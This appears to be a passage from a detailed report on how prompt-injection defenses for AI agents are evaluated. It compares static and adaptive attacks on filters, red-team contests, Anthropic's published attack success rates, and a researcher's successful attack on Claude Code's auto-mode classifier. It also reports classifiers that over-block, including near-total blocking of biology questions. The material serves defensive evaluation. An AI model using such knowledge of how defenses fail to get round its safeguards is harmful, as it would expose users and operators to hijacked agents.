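| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
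|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (second run) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

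The top row shows how a static test can make a defense look better than it is. GPT-5 Mini resisted every static attack without a defense, so even a product that did nothing would have scored a perfect 0% when tested with it.

Adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to ignore injected instructions. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate, and this study's static test found 5%. Of the other four defenses, StruQ failed in every case tested, and so did Data Sentinel, which plants a secret and checks whether outside text disrupts it. Circuit Breakers and RPO, which defend against jailbreaks, failed 100% and 98% of the time.

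PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. The filter also slowed the attacker, raising the median successful search from 13 queries to 46. This may matter to an operator who can spot and block repeated attempts.

The researchers conclude that defenses that only change the prompt, such as Spotlighting, add no robustness. The Gemini results fit that conclusion, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. The drop could be luck, because the researchers ran the search only once per scenario and say results vary a lot between runs. Or a weak defense may help a model that is already hard to fool.

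The human part of the study was a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat every challenge without knowing which defense, if any, they faced. The automated search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that it and the participants both attempted, while at least one participant succeeded in each.

This comparison favors the humans because it sets hundreds of people against a single run of the software. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two more scenarios than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Still, an operator faces all its attackers at once, so the humans' combined result is closer to the real threat. That result also shows that the search missed working attacks in about nine scenarios.

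The researchers tested different defenses with different benchmarks, models and attack methods, and they warn against using the results to rank the defenses. They also left out defenses that commit the agent to a plan before it reads any outside text, because the attacks were bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. The results therefore provide little evidence about defenses that restrict what an agent can do.

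### The gap in 2026

Later studies found the same gap between static and adaptive results, but its size varied enormously. PIGuard appears in three of them:

| Attacker's method | Model | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with up to 800 queries per scenario | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
| Six rounds of revision, seeing only successes | GPT-4o mini | 0% | 28.0% |
| Six rounds of revision, seeing only successes | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 4.6% |
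| Rewriting with ten strategies, then revising | Qwen3-4B | 22–27% | 79% |

The first row is from *The Attacker Moves Second*. The next two are from Ma and colleagues, whose benchmark, AutoDojo, uses a model to diagnose why earlier attacks failed and write a new one. Their attacker has a much smaller budget and a harder job, because it has to find one text that works for different users with different requests. The larger search in the first row only had to find something that worked in each scenario. Even this limited attacker has some success against a filter that stopped every static attack.

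AutoDojo also compares requests by how much they leave to outside text. Some users specify everything, such as the new address to put on an account, while others tell the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list at a web address. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o mini, attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time on fully specified requests and 54.2% of the time on open-ended ones. A test made up of precise requests will therefore make a filter look better than it is, especially if its customers bought an agent to handle open-ended requests.

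Of the ten defenses in AutoDojo, several that limit the agent's actions instead of looking for suspicious text kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of request. In a few other cases, AutoDojo did worse than the static attack because Ma and colleagues required it to produce a new attack. A real attacker without that requirement would use the static one.

The last row of the table is from PIArena, which covers tasks such as question answering and document summarization. Geng and colleagues found an even larger gap for PISanitizer, which tries to remove injected text. Its failure rate was 4% on one static attack, 11% on another, and 86% on the adaptive attack. A defense called Attention Tracker stopped nearly all attacks, but when there was no attack, the defended model averaged 15% on ordinary tasks, compared with 74% for the undefended model.

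In the task-alignment study by He and colleagues, the success rate of the best attack, averaged across defenses on Qwen3-4B, rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. But the static figure comes from 420 cases, and the adaptive figure comes from 40 that the researchers picked as vulnerable because running every attack on all 420 would have cost too much. Static attacks would probably also have succeeded more often on those 40, but selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Some defenses with low static rates failed in as many as half of the 40 cases. If such a defense had failed against 2% of the 420 static attacks, or about eight, its static rate on the 40 would be only 20% even if all eight were among them.

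None of these studies separates the effect of learning from the effect of persistence. Jain and colleagues, whose benchmark appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, did so directly. In three scenarios, they gave an attacking model up to 15 attempts. It won 13 of 36 contests when it could see its earlier attempts and the agent's responses, and none when it couldn't. In these scenarios, then, the attacker's success came from what it learned.

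In their main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attack and defend across 21 scenarios. The defenders failed in 0% to 1% of contests on the first attempt and in 7.9% to 16.8% by the fifteenth (8.3% to 19.0% in the conference abstract by Jain and colleagues). These rates are much lower than those in the other studies, perhaps because the defenders are stronger models and the attacker has only 15 attempts. The agents in this benchmark also have no tools, so a failure means a bad answer rather than a harmful action such as stealing a file.

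### When the search finds nothing

RAISED, the October 2026 study that tested PromptGuard on Gemma, also introduced a defense that trains a model to behave the same way whether or not its input contains an injection. On AgentDojo's static attacks, the defense cut the success rate on Gemma from 39.5% to 1.0%, with almost no loss of ordinary performance.

Dhouib and colleagues then tried PISmith, an adaptive attack that trains an attacking model by rewarding it for successes. For most combinations of model and defense, the reward stayed at zero throughout. They wrote that a failed optimization run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness", left the runs out of their results, and limited their claims to static attacks.

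An attacker that learns from rewards needs to succeed occasionally in order to improve. If its first few thousand attempts all fail, it learns nothing from them, and the test amounts to a large static test with poor attacks. An excellent defense, an attack badly tuned for this model, and a bug in the code would all produce the same result. The image researchers who hid their gradients had made a similar mistake when they concluded that their defenses worked, because the attacks had failed only for lack of a useful gradient to follow.

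The simplest way to tell these cases apart is to run the same attack against the same model with the defense switched off. If the attack still fails, either the attack is weak or the model was already resistant, so the original result isn't evidence that the defense works. The evaluator can also give the attacker a better start. Geng and colleagues begin with ten rewriting strategies because a search that starts from a plain request rarely gets its first success. A graded score also helps, because the attacker can use it to improve before the first success. A human attacker can help too, since people can learn from failures without a score. If these attacks also fail, the owner has some reason for confidence, but only about attackers no better than those tested.

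### Too expensive, too variable, too generous?

Adaptive testing can be cheap if it only has to find out whether a defense is badly broken, although cost is the usual complaint about it. He et al. cut their test from 420 cases to 40 because of cost, and few companies can recruit 500 people. But in the largest study, the median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defense, and AutoDojo exposed several filters in six rounds. A company that can't afford even this can ask an engineer who didn't build the defense to spend two days trying to break it. Testing becomes expensive once the easy attacks have failed and the evaluator wants to know how much more effort a successful attack would take.

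A more serious complaint is that adaptive tests are hard to standardize. From the PIGuard table, a vendor could quote 4.6% and a competitor 79%, and both would be citing published research. Ma and colleagues also object that attacks made with human help are neither reproducible nor scalable. A buyer choosing between two filters should insist that both be tested with the same model, scenarios, attack method and budget, and ideally with several attack methods, since a single method may happen to favor one filter.

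A successful attack shows that a defense can fail, and others can confirm this by running the attack again, without reproducing the search that found it. Readers need to trust the searcher's skill only when the search finds no attack.

Critics also say that these tests give attackers unrealistic access. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the search against filters used each filter's confidence score, which a criminal emailing a stranger would never see. The objection is fair for those results, and an operator that never reveals the score should also run the test without it. Ma and colleagues describe the study as using a "white-box attacker", meaning one with full access, but only one of the twelve defenses faced an attack that needed the model's internal calculations. The human participants had no special access, and AutoDojo's attacker, which learns only which of its attacks succeed, still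 got past most of the filters.

Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defense works at all, not how hard it is to break. That is sensible for research, but an operator needs to know both. A defense that costs $5,000 to break may be good enough for an assistant that only drafts replies. The most useful result is a curve of the attacker's success rate at each level of spending, with separate curves for attackers who do and don't know the design.

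### What static tests are still good for

A bad result on a static test is reliable. If a filter lets through attacks that have been public for a year, it can be rejected without hiring people to attack it. Static tests also take little enough effort to run after every software update, so they are good at catching a defense that has stopped working by accident. Many real attackers put in little effort, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. A static test measures this fairly well as long as its attacks are recent.

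A good result on a static test is much less informative than a bad one, and static tests can even misrank two defenses against an attacker who adapts. In PIArena, the two static attacks succeeded less often against PISanitizer than against PIGuard (4% versus 22%, and 11% versus 27%), but the adaptive attack succeeded more often against PISanitizer (86% versus 79%).

Attacks that beat one model often fail against others. Jain and colleagues saved 62 successful attack sequences and replayed them. The attacks worked 67.2% of the time against the model each had originally beaten, but only 11.8% of the time against the other two models. A company that tests its agent with attacks collected from a different model may therefore find few weaknesses, even if its agent has just as many. Even against the original model, a known attack can fail by chance, so an engineer should replay it many times before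 recording the weakness as fixed.

### Ten thousand copies of one attack

Red teams, the people or programs that attack a system to test it, often report how many successful attacks they found, but that number can be almost meaningless. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which two automated tools attacked the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and attacked it in three new ways.

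PISmith's larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defense. At worst, the model trained on it failed on 19 of 40 tasks, while the model trained on RL-Hammer's attacks failed on 11. *PIPETTE* (2026), which reports the experiment, suggests that PISmith had scored so well by applying the same few strategies to more and more tasks. Both tools had a check to encourage variety, but it didn't measure whether an attack used a new strategy. According to Zorz, RL-Hammer's developers found that the tool could satisfy the check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

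In the experiment, 2,850 extra attacks brought no visible benefit, which is reason enough not to judge a red team by how many attacks it collects. The experiment is too small to show that a larger collection does harm, because a gap as wide as 19 to 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten, and on a second model the gap was a single task.

Sometimes the rules of the test encourage duplicates. In the human contest, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded when it had no defense, and 23.8% succeeded when PromptGuard protected it. PromptGuard only blocks text, so it is unlikely to have made the model easier to fool. The contest paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, so anyone who found one had good reason to submit shorter versions, and each success raised the rate.

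Counting distinct texts doesn't solve this. Jain and colleagues report that pooling three attacking models produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker. But they removed only exact duplicates, and there were none, since the number of distinct inputs equals the number of contests won. The three models together also had three times as many contests as any single model. The result therefore shows that more attempts bring more successes, not that different models find different kinds of weakness.

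Evaluators should sort successful attacks by technique and report how many techniques worked, and in how many scenarios. *AutoPI* (2026) does this with a fixed catalog and measures how much of it an attacker has covered. This makes two red teams easier to compare, but a fixed catalog has no place for techniques nobody has thought of yet. Evaluators should therefore keep a category for attacks that fit nowhere else and read those first.

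### When to stop

If a single failure would be intolerable, testers can stop after one confirmed successful attack, at least until someone changes the defense. Deciding when to stop is harder if testers keep finding nothing, or find a little more each day.

Limiting the number of attack attempts for convenience can understate how often an attacker would succeed. Jain and colleagues stopped at 15 attempts to save computing costs, while the success rate was still rising. Their 7.9% to 16.8% therefore applies only to an attacker who stops there, and a more persistent one would probably do better. A success rate that has stopped rising isn't conclusive either. The automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second* usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries, yet people then broke every scenario it had missed. When one method stops making progress, the evaluator should switch to another,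 or at least restart the first from a different place.

The testing budget should come from the threat model. Suppose a stolen set of tax documents is worth $2,000 to a criminal whose time is worth $50 an hour (both figures are invented). The criminal could spend up to 40 hours on one victim without losing money, so a 10-hour test is too short. If the same attack would work on a thousand customers, even 40 hours is far too little, and the company may not be able to afford to test for as long as an attacker could profitably work. It then has to rely on limiting what the assistant can do.

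Within the budget, testing can reasonably stop when several different methods, including attacks by skilled people who know the design, have each gone a long time without finding a new technique. The evaluator should choose that length of time before starting, to avoid the temptation to stop after a week without new attacks. The result applies only to the system tested. Most of the saved attacks failed when Jain and colleagues tried them on another model, so a company that replaces the model behind its assistant may find that all its known attacks have stopped working. It should then test again from the beginning, because the new model will have weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

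## Security defenses: what an average success rate hides

Reports often reduce the result of a long adaptive test to a single percentage, which can hide a much higher risk in particular scenarios. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that 0.54% of attempted prompt injections had succeeded against Claude Opus 5 when it operated a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. All the successes came from one of the test's 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded about once in every 13 attempts.

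### Counting attempts and counting scenarios

The attacker had 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in all, so a 0.54% success rate means 15 attempts succeeded. Anthropic also reported that the attacker succeeded in only one scenario, so all 15 successes must have come from it. The success rate was therefore 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13.

The 0.54% is an attempt-level success rate, the share of all attempts that succeed. One in 14 is the scenario-level success rate, the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Comparing the two shows how evenly the risk is spread across scenarios. In the coding test, 0.56% of 8,000 attempts succeeded, almost the same rate as in computer use, but the attacker broke 13 of 40 scenarios. If every attempt had the same 0.56% chance of success, the formula for repeated attempts would predict about 27 broken scenarios.

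Professional red-teamers wrote the attacks for Anthropic's browser test, which had 129 scenarios with ten attempts in each. The table gives the results for Opus 5 without added safeguards and with "thinking" on, which lets the model reason before it acts. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Setting | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Predicted if risk were equal | Success rate in broken scenarios |
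|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 45 of 8,000 (0.56%) | 13 of 40 | 27 | 1.7% |
| Computer use | 15 of 2,800 (0.54%) | 1 of 14 | 9 | 7.5% |
| Browser | about 48 of 1,290 (3.70%) | 11 of 129 | 41 | about 44% |

Let $p_j$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds in scenario $j$, and let $J$ be the number of scenarios. The attempt-level rate estimates the average of the $p_j$. If attempts within a scenario are independent, the expected scenario-level rate after $k$ attempts is

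$$R(k) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left[1-(1-p_j)^k\right]$$

For a given average, $R(k)$ is highest when all the $p_j$ are equal. A scenario counts as broken only once, so most successes don't raise the count when they cluster in a few scenarios. In computer use, all 15 successes were in the same scenario, so 14 of them didn't raise the count.

### What clustering means for a defender

A company can't tell from the 0.54% average whether its agent is at risk. These attacks may hardly threaten an agent that never does anything like the task in the weak scenario, but if an agent does that task all day, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed about 54% of the time, compared with about 5% at the average rate. An attacker who knows about the weak scenario will aim for it, so under the worst-case standard its 7.5% success rate matters more than the average.

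The average also depends on which scenarios the testers included. Adding 14 more scenarios that nobody could break would have halved the attempt-level rate to 0.27% without making any user safer.

Risk is easier to reduce when it is concentrated in one scenario. An engineer can study that scenario and, for example, make the agent ask the user before it takes that kind of action. The successful attacks in coding came from 13 scenarios, so fixing one would leave 12. In that case, it may help more if the operator limits the number of attempts. At 1.7% per attempt, an attacker has about a 16% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, compared with 97% in 200.

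That 1.7% is an average over the broken coding scenarios, and Anthropic doesn't give the rate for the worst one. With 45 successes in 13 scenarios, the worst could have had anywhere from 4 successes in 200 attempts (2%) to 33 (16.5%). Even a single scenario's rate can understate the risk if the attacker was still learning. If the 15 computer-use successes had all come in the last 50 attempts, the attacker would have been succeeding 30% of the time by the end, and a criminal could start from the version of the attack that worked. Evaluators should therefore also record which attempt was the first to succeed.

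The two rates can show different amounts of improvement. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the attempt-level rate in coding fell more than twelvefold, from 7.03% to 0.56%, but the number of broken scenarios fell only from 23 to 13. In the browser test, Claude Sonnet 5's attempt-level rate was about a quarter of Opus 5's (0.93% against 3.70%), but attackers broke 9 scenarios with Sonnet 5 and 11 with Opus 5. An attacker who had ten attempts and needed only one success would therefore have done about equally well against either model.

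Sometimes the rates move in opposite directions. Anthropic's products use "probes", which inspect the content a tool returns and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. When the testers added probes to Claude Mythos 5 in coding, successful attempts fell from 36 to 33, but broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. The probes probably didn't weaken the model, because a change of three scenarios could easily be chance.

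Clustering also makes a test smaller than it looks. If testers make $n$ attempts, with $m$ in each scenario, the results carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent attempts. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two attempts in the same scenario. It is 0 if the scenario makes no difference and 1 if every attempt in a scenario has the same result. In the computer-use test, $\rho$ was only about 0.07, but with 200 attempts per scenario that is enough to make 2,800 attempts worth about 190. Another 14 scenarios of the same kind could easily have given a rate of zero, or of 1.5%. Making 400 attempts in each scenario would hardly have improved the estimate, whereas testing 28 scenarios would have doubled the useful information.

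### More attempts, or a better attacker

In February 2026, Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.6 after one attempt and after 200. These are the same two measures under different names, since the figure for 200 attempts is the share of scenarios in which at least one of them succeeded. With thinking on, the results were:

| Claude Opus 4.6 | One attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0% | 0% |
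| Computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Computer use, with safeguards | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Computer use, earlier attacker, no safeguards | 0% | 0% |

The 78.6% is 11 scenarios out of 14. The three that were not broken are also evidence of clustering, because if every attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, 200 attempts would almost certainly have broken all 14. The safeguards prevented nearly half of the single attempts that would have succeeded, but they protected only three of the 11 scenarios against an attacker with 200 attempts.

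The last row shows how much a result can depend on the attacker. Shade, Anthropic's automated attacker, had a 0% success rate after 200 attempts against the previous model, Opus 4.5, with thinking on, so Anthropic worked with Gray Swan to obtain a stronger version. The new version broke 11 of the 14 scenarios with Opus 4.5 too, raising the reported success rate against the same model to 78.6%. A buyer who compared the old figure for one model with the new figure for another would mostly be measuring the difference between the two versions of Shade.

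Anthropic expects lower attack success rates in real use because its computer-use scenarios are simplified and the agent always encounters the injected text. The July tests also favor the attacker. Shade trains on the test scenarios and gets many attempts, while a criminal doesn't know the target's setup and may attract attention by trying repeatedly. But the July coding test also puts the attacker at a disadvantage, because Shade trained against earlier models and the testers then used its attacks on Opus 5. Attacks often fail against a different model, so an attacker who trained against Opus 5 itself might have done considerably better.

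### A benchmark built from a competition

On the Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic used in July, the success rate against Opus 4.8 rose from 0.5% after one attempt to 5.5% after 15, and the rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.2% to 2.0%. When success is this rare and the attempts aren't too similar, the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts.

The benchmark grew out of a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000. Each scenario began with a conversation in which a user had given an agent a harmless task. Participants could insert text in one place that an outsider might control, such as an email or a code comment. They could read the conversation first, and they knew exactly which harmful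 action to cause. Real attackers seldom know that much, but they can sometimes follow up over several messages, which participants couldn't do.

To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's reply kept the user from noticing. The second check is part of the reason only 8,648 attempts succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate, 8.5%, but it took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, 0.5%, but it took the harmful action in between 1% and 3% of attempts. An attack fails the second check if the assistant sends a user's tax documents to a stranger and then tells the user, who may be glad to know but can't undo the disclosure.

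Successful attacks on Opus 4.5 were also clustered. Participants broke 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results and never succeeded in the other 24. They succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

For the version of the benchmark that Anthropic used, participants attacked a new set of 28 scenarios, and the organizers selected 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models. The test is static, so an attacker with 15 attempts uses 15 attacks from this collection and doesn't learn from the failures.

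A model's score depends heavily on which model the attacks first worked on. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the earlier round on every model. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while those from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, had a 0% success rate on Opus 4.5. A benchmark made mostly from attacks on weak models would therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable.

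Choosing attacks that transfer well reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the participants wrote their attacks months before Opus 5 came out. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score isn't comparable because participants did attack that model. Gray Swan also gives AI companies the successful attacks on their own models so that they can strengthen later models. Models may therefore improve faster on the benchmark than against new kinds of attack.

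Some gaps between models are too large for such details to explain easily. A single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards but tested its competitors' models through their public services, which may include safeguards, a difference that favors the competitors. Opus 5 no longer holds the record. In September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on this benchmark, and in November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that model's successor.

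### Coding, browsing and computer use

Attacks in the earlier round succeeded most often against agents that used tools such as email or home controls (4.82%), followed by computer use (3.13%) and coding (2.51%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that models resisted attacks best in coding because those scenarios came from real coding sessions, which may resemble the data companies use for safety training. Nobody has tested that explanation, and the order of the three categories is also uncertain.

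The published margins of error are very narrow, with a 95% interval for computer use of 2.96% to 3.31%. An interval that narrow depends on treating every attempt as independent, but there were only eight computer-use scenarios, and participants could choose which to attack. With eight different scenarios, computer use might have ranked first or last. Results in different scenarios aren't independent either, because participants reuse attacks that work. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks to the collection, and together they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

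Individual models also depart from the overall order. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 16.2% of computer-use attempts, nearly twice its failure rate with tools. Opus 4.5, far more robust in general, also failed more often in computer use (1.1%) than with tools (0.6%).

In Anthropic's own tests, the ranking of settings by attack success differs between models. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in most computer-use scenarios and no coding scenarios, while attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in a third of coding scenarios and only one computer-use scenario. A higher share of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded in the browser test than in either the coding or computer-use test. But the tests also used different attackers. The coding and computer-use attackers were automated and had 200 attempts per scenario, while the browser attackers were professionals who had ten. A low rate in coding could mean that coding agents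 are safer, or only that their attacker was less well prepared. Buyers should look at the setting closest to their own product and compare models only within it.

An agent in a browser test can't fall for an attack on a page it never opens. If testers counted unseen attacks as failed attacks, an agent that got lost on the way to the page would appear secure. In tests of Opus 4.6, Anthropic counted only the injections the model had viewed. For Opus 5, it chose scenarios in which the agent always sees the attack.

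### What zero successes can show

If $n$ independent attempts each have a chance $p$ of success, the probability that they all fail is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if all $n$ attempts fail, the true success rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

By this rule, the success rate against Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier checks each action, is below about 0.4%, because all 720 attempts failed. Testers from the company Trajectory Labs made ten attempts in each of the 72 scenarios, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

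The 720 attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, so they are not independent. If all ten runs of a scenario always had the same result, the test would have only 72 independent results, and the bound would be about 4%. The right bound is probably between that and the one for 720 independent attempts. We can't estimate $\rho$ from a test with no successes, but the July browser test also used ten attempts per scenario, and there $\rho$ was at least 0.35 for Opus 5 without safeguards. With that value, 720 attempts give about as much information as 170 independent ones.

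| Correlation within a scenario ($\rho$) | Equivalent independent attempts | Upper bound on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.35 | about 170 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 72 | about 4% |

Trajectory Labs tested three Claude models in 720 runs each, and no attack succeeded. Pooling the runs would lower the calculated upper bound on the attack success rate, but the extra runs add little evidence because the models faced the same scenarios.

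All of these bounds are valid only for attacks like the ones in the sample. Opus 4.5's earlier score of 0% in computer use, for example, came from 2,800 failed attempts across 14 scenarios. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1%, or about 20% if each scenario counts only once. The stronger version of Shade then broke 79% of the scenarios.

The 720 failures also reveal little about what auto mode adds. Trajectory Labs' attackers had optimized their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. When the newest Claude models faced the same attacks with no safeguards at all, only 0.09% succeeded on average, or about two in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The attacks were more effective against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, where 19.03% succeeded, and 5.83% succeeded when Codex's own automatic reviewer was on.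 The test is therefore good evidence that the newest Claude models resist this collection of attacks.

In a second, more direct test of the classifier, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and counted how many the classifier missed. It missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

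A classifier can miss 7% of attacks and the system can still record no successes in 720 attempts, because an injection has to fool the model before the classifier needs to block anything. If the two failures were independent, an attack that fools the model 0.09% of the time and gets past the classifier 7% of the time would succeed about 0.006% of the time. But an attacker would look for an injection that defeats both, so a defender shouldn't rely on that estimate.

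### The targeted attack on auto mode

Johann Rehberger's later attack on auto mode succeeded 60% to 80% of the time in small samples. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that he tested three versions five times each, so each version worked three or four times. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. This uncertainty hardly matters for a worst-case test, because even a 15% success rate is enough for an attacker who can try again. Rehberger called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

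Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. By his account, the company described it as a convenience with a best-effort classifier, "not a security guarantee". *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* adds that Anthropic closed his report as "Informative". The reply is consistent with the August 7 article, in which Anthropic wrote that auto mode does not eliminate risk and that people should still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But in the same article Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on most plans, and in October it said it would make it the default in most of its other apps too. Many people who now use auto mode never chose it, and few of them are likely to have read the caveat.

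Rehberger used a different kind of attack, which Willison called a "confused environment attack", so his result doesn't contradict the 720 failures. A test ten times as large would probably have missed it too if it used only the original kinds of attack. Under the worst-case standard, one confirmed attack is enough for auto mode to fail for any use where a single success would be intolerable. Neither result shows how often real attackers succeed, which depends on how many of them find attacks like Rehberger's and on what they try first.

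Auto mode may still be safer than Claude Code's earlier default, which asked users to approve each command. Users approved 97% of those requests. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The day after auto mode was announced, Willison accepted that it was better than constant approval. But he wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results, and he could already think of an attack that he didn't see how auto mode could stop.

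No attacker had designed the commands in this study to get past the classifier, so the 89% is an average of the kind used for policy filters. It supports switching from careless clicking to auto mode, but not leaving the agent unattended with access to a company's passwords.

### What a report should include

Attack results alone can also make a good change look bad. When Anthropic updated its browser safeguards for Opus 4.6, the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded rose from one to three out of 389, which may be due to chance. On real traffic, the new safeguards raised one-fifteenth as many false alarms as the old ones.

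Besides raising false alarms, a defense can add maintenance work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes sandboxing, which confines the agent to an isolated environment where it can do little damage, as safe but high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability. An evaluator should measure the work a defense creates or prevents on the same system, in the same configuration, that faced the attacks. Otherwise a vendor could report security under a strict setting and usefulness under a lenient one.

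The table below lists the minimum a reader needs, with two of the tests as examples. The coding results are for Opus 5 with thinking on.

| What to report | Opus 5 in coding | Auto mode, tested by Trajectory Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 45 of 8,000 without safeguards | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Scenarios broken | 13 of 40 | 0 of 72 |
| Worst scenario | Not given; between 2% and 16.5% | 0 of 10 |
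| Attacker's budget | 200 attempts per scenario, after training on the same scenarios with older models | 10 attempts per scenario, with attacks optimized against Opus 4.7 |
| Safeguards on and off | With probes on: 14 of 8,000 attempts and 4 of 40 scenarios | With auto mode off: 0.09% of attempts, averaged over the newest models |
| Loss of usefulness | Not given with the attack results | Not given with the attack results |

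## Policy filters that face determined evaders

Many policy filters have adversaries too. Spammers reword their advertisements, abusive users invent code words, and a few people want a chatbot's help making a weapon. If these filters also need testing against attackers, the distinction between policy filters and security defenses might seem to disappear.

The distinction survives, but it depends on two separate properties. One is whether careful people dispute the right answers. The other is whether the people who write the input adapt to the filter. Either can occur without the other:

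| | Authors rarely adapt | Authors adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Answer usually clear | Personal data pasted by accident | Spam, prompt injection |
| Answer often disputed | A tenant's angry post | Coded abuse, requests for dangerous technical help |

A filter that enforces a disputed rule against determined evaders needs testing both on labeled posts and by attack. Suppose the town forum bans calling Peter Hale a parasite, and the filter starts removing the word. His angrier tenants switch to calling him "the lodger". Last month's test posts don't contain the nickname, so the filter's score on them stays the same while the abuse gets through. Better labels on those posts wouldn't have predicted the nickname. The moderators also disagree about whether "the lodger" is abuse or a joke, and attacking the filter won't settle that. If the filter starts removing the word, it will also remove posts from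 people with a room to let.

### The classifiers on Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has filters with both properties. It runs extra classifiers on top of the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of vetted organizations could use. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic's apps tell the user about the switch.

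People can disagree about what a filter should block because the same request can come from a defender or a criminal. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. Activities like breaking into a system to test it fall in between, and security professionals do this every day with the owner's permission. Whether to help depends on who is asking and whether they have that permission, and a classifier usually can't determine either. The same problem arises in biology, where making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic also expects skilled and well-funded people to try to get past the filters.

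It responded by blocking many requests that it believed were harmless, a buffer it calls a "safety margin". This buffer makes sense because the blocking threshold should depend on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as wrongly sending a harmless one to Opus 4.8, the filter should block anything with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and said it wanted to reduce false positives as quickly as it could. The 5% figure includes harmful requests and counts sessions rather than requests, so it is not a false positive rate. The classifiers could also have triggered much more often than average for some users. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the model launched with almost all biology questions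 blocked. If 4% of sessions concerned biology, nearly every biologist could have lost access to Fable 5 while the average stayed below 5%.

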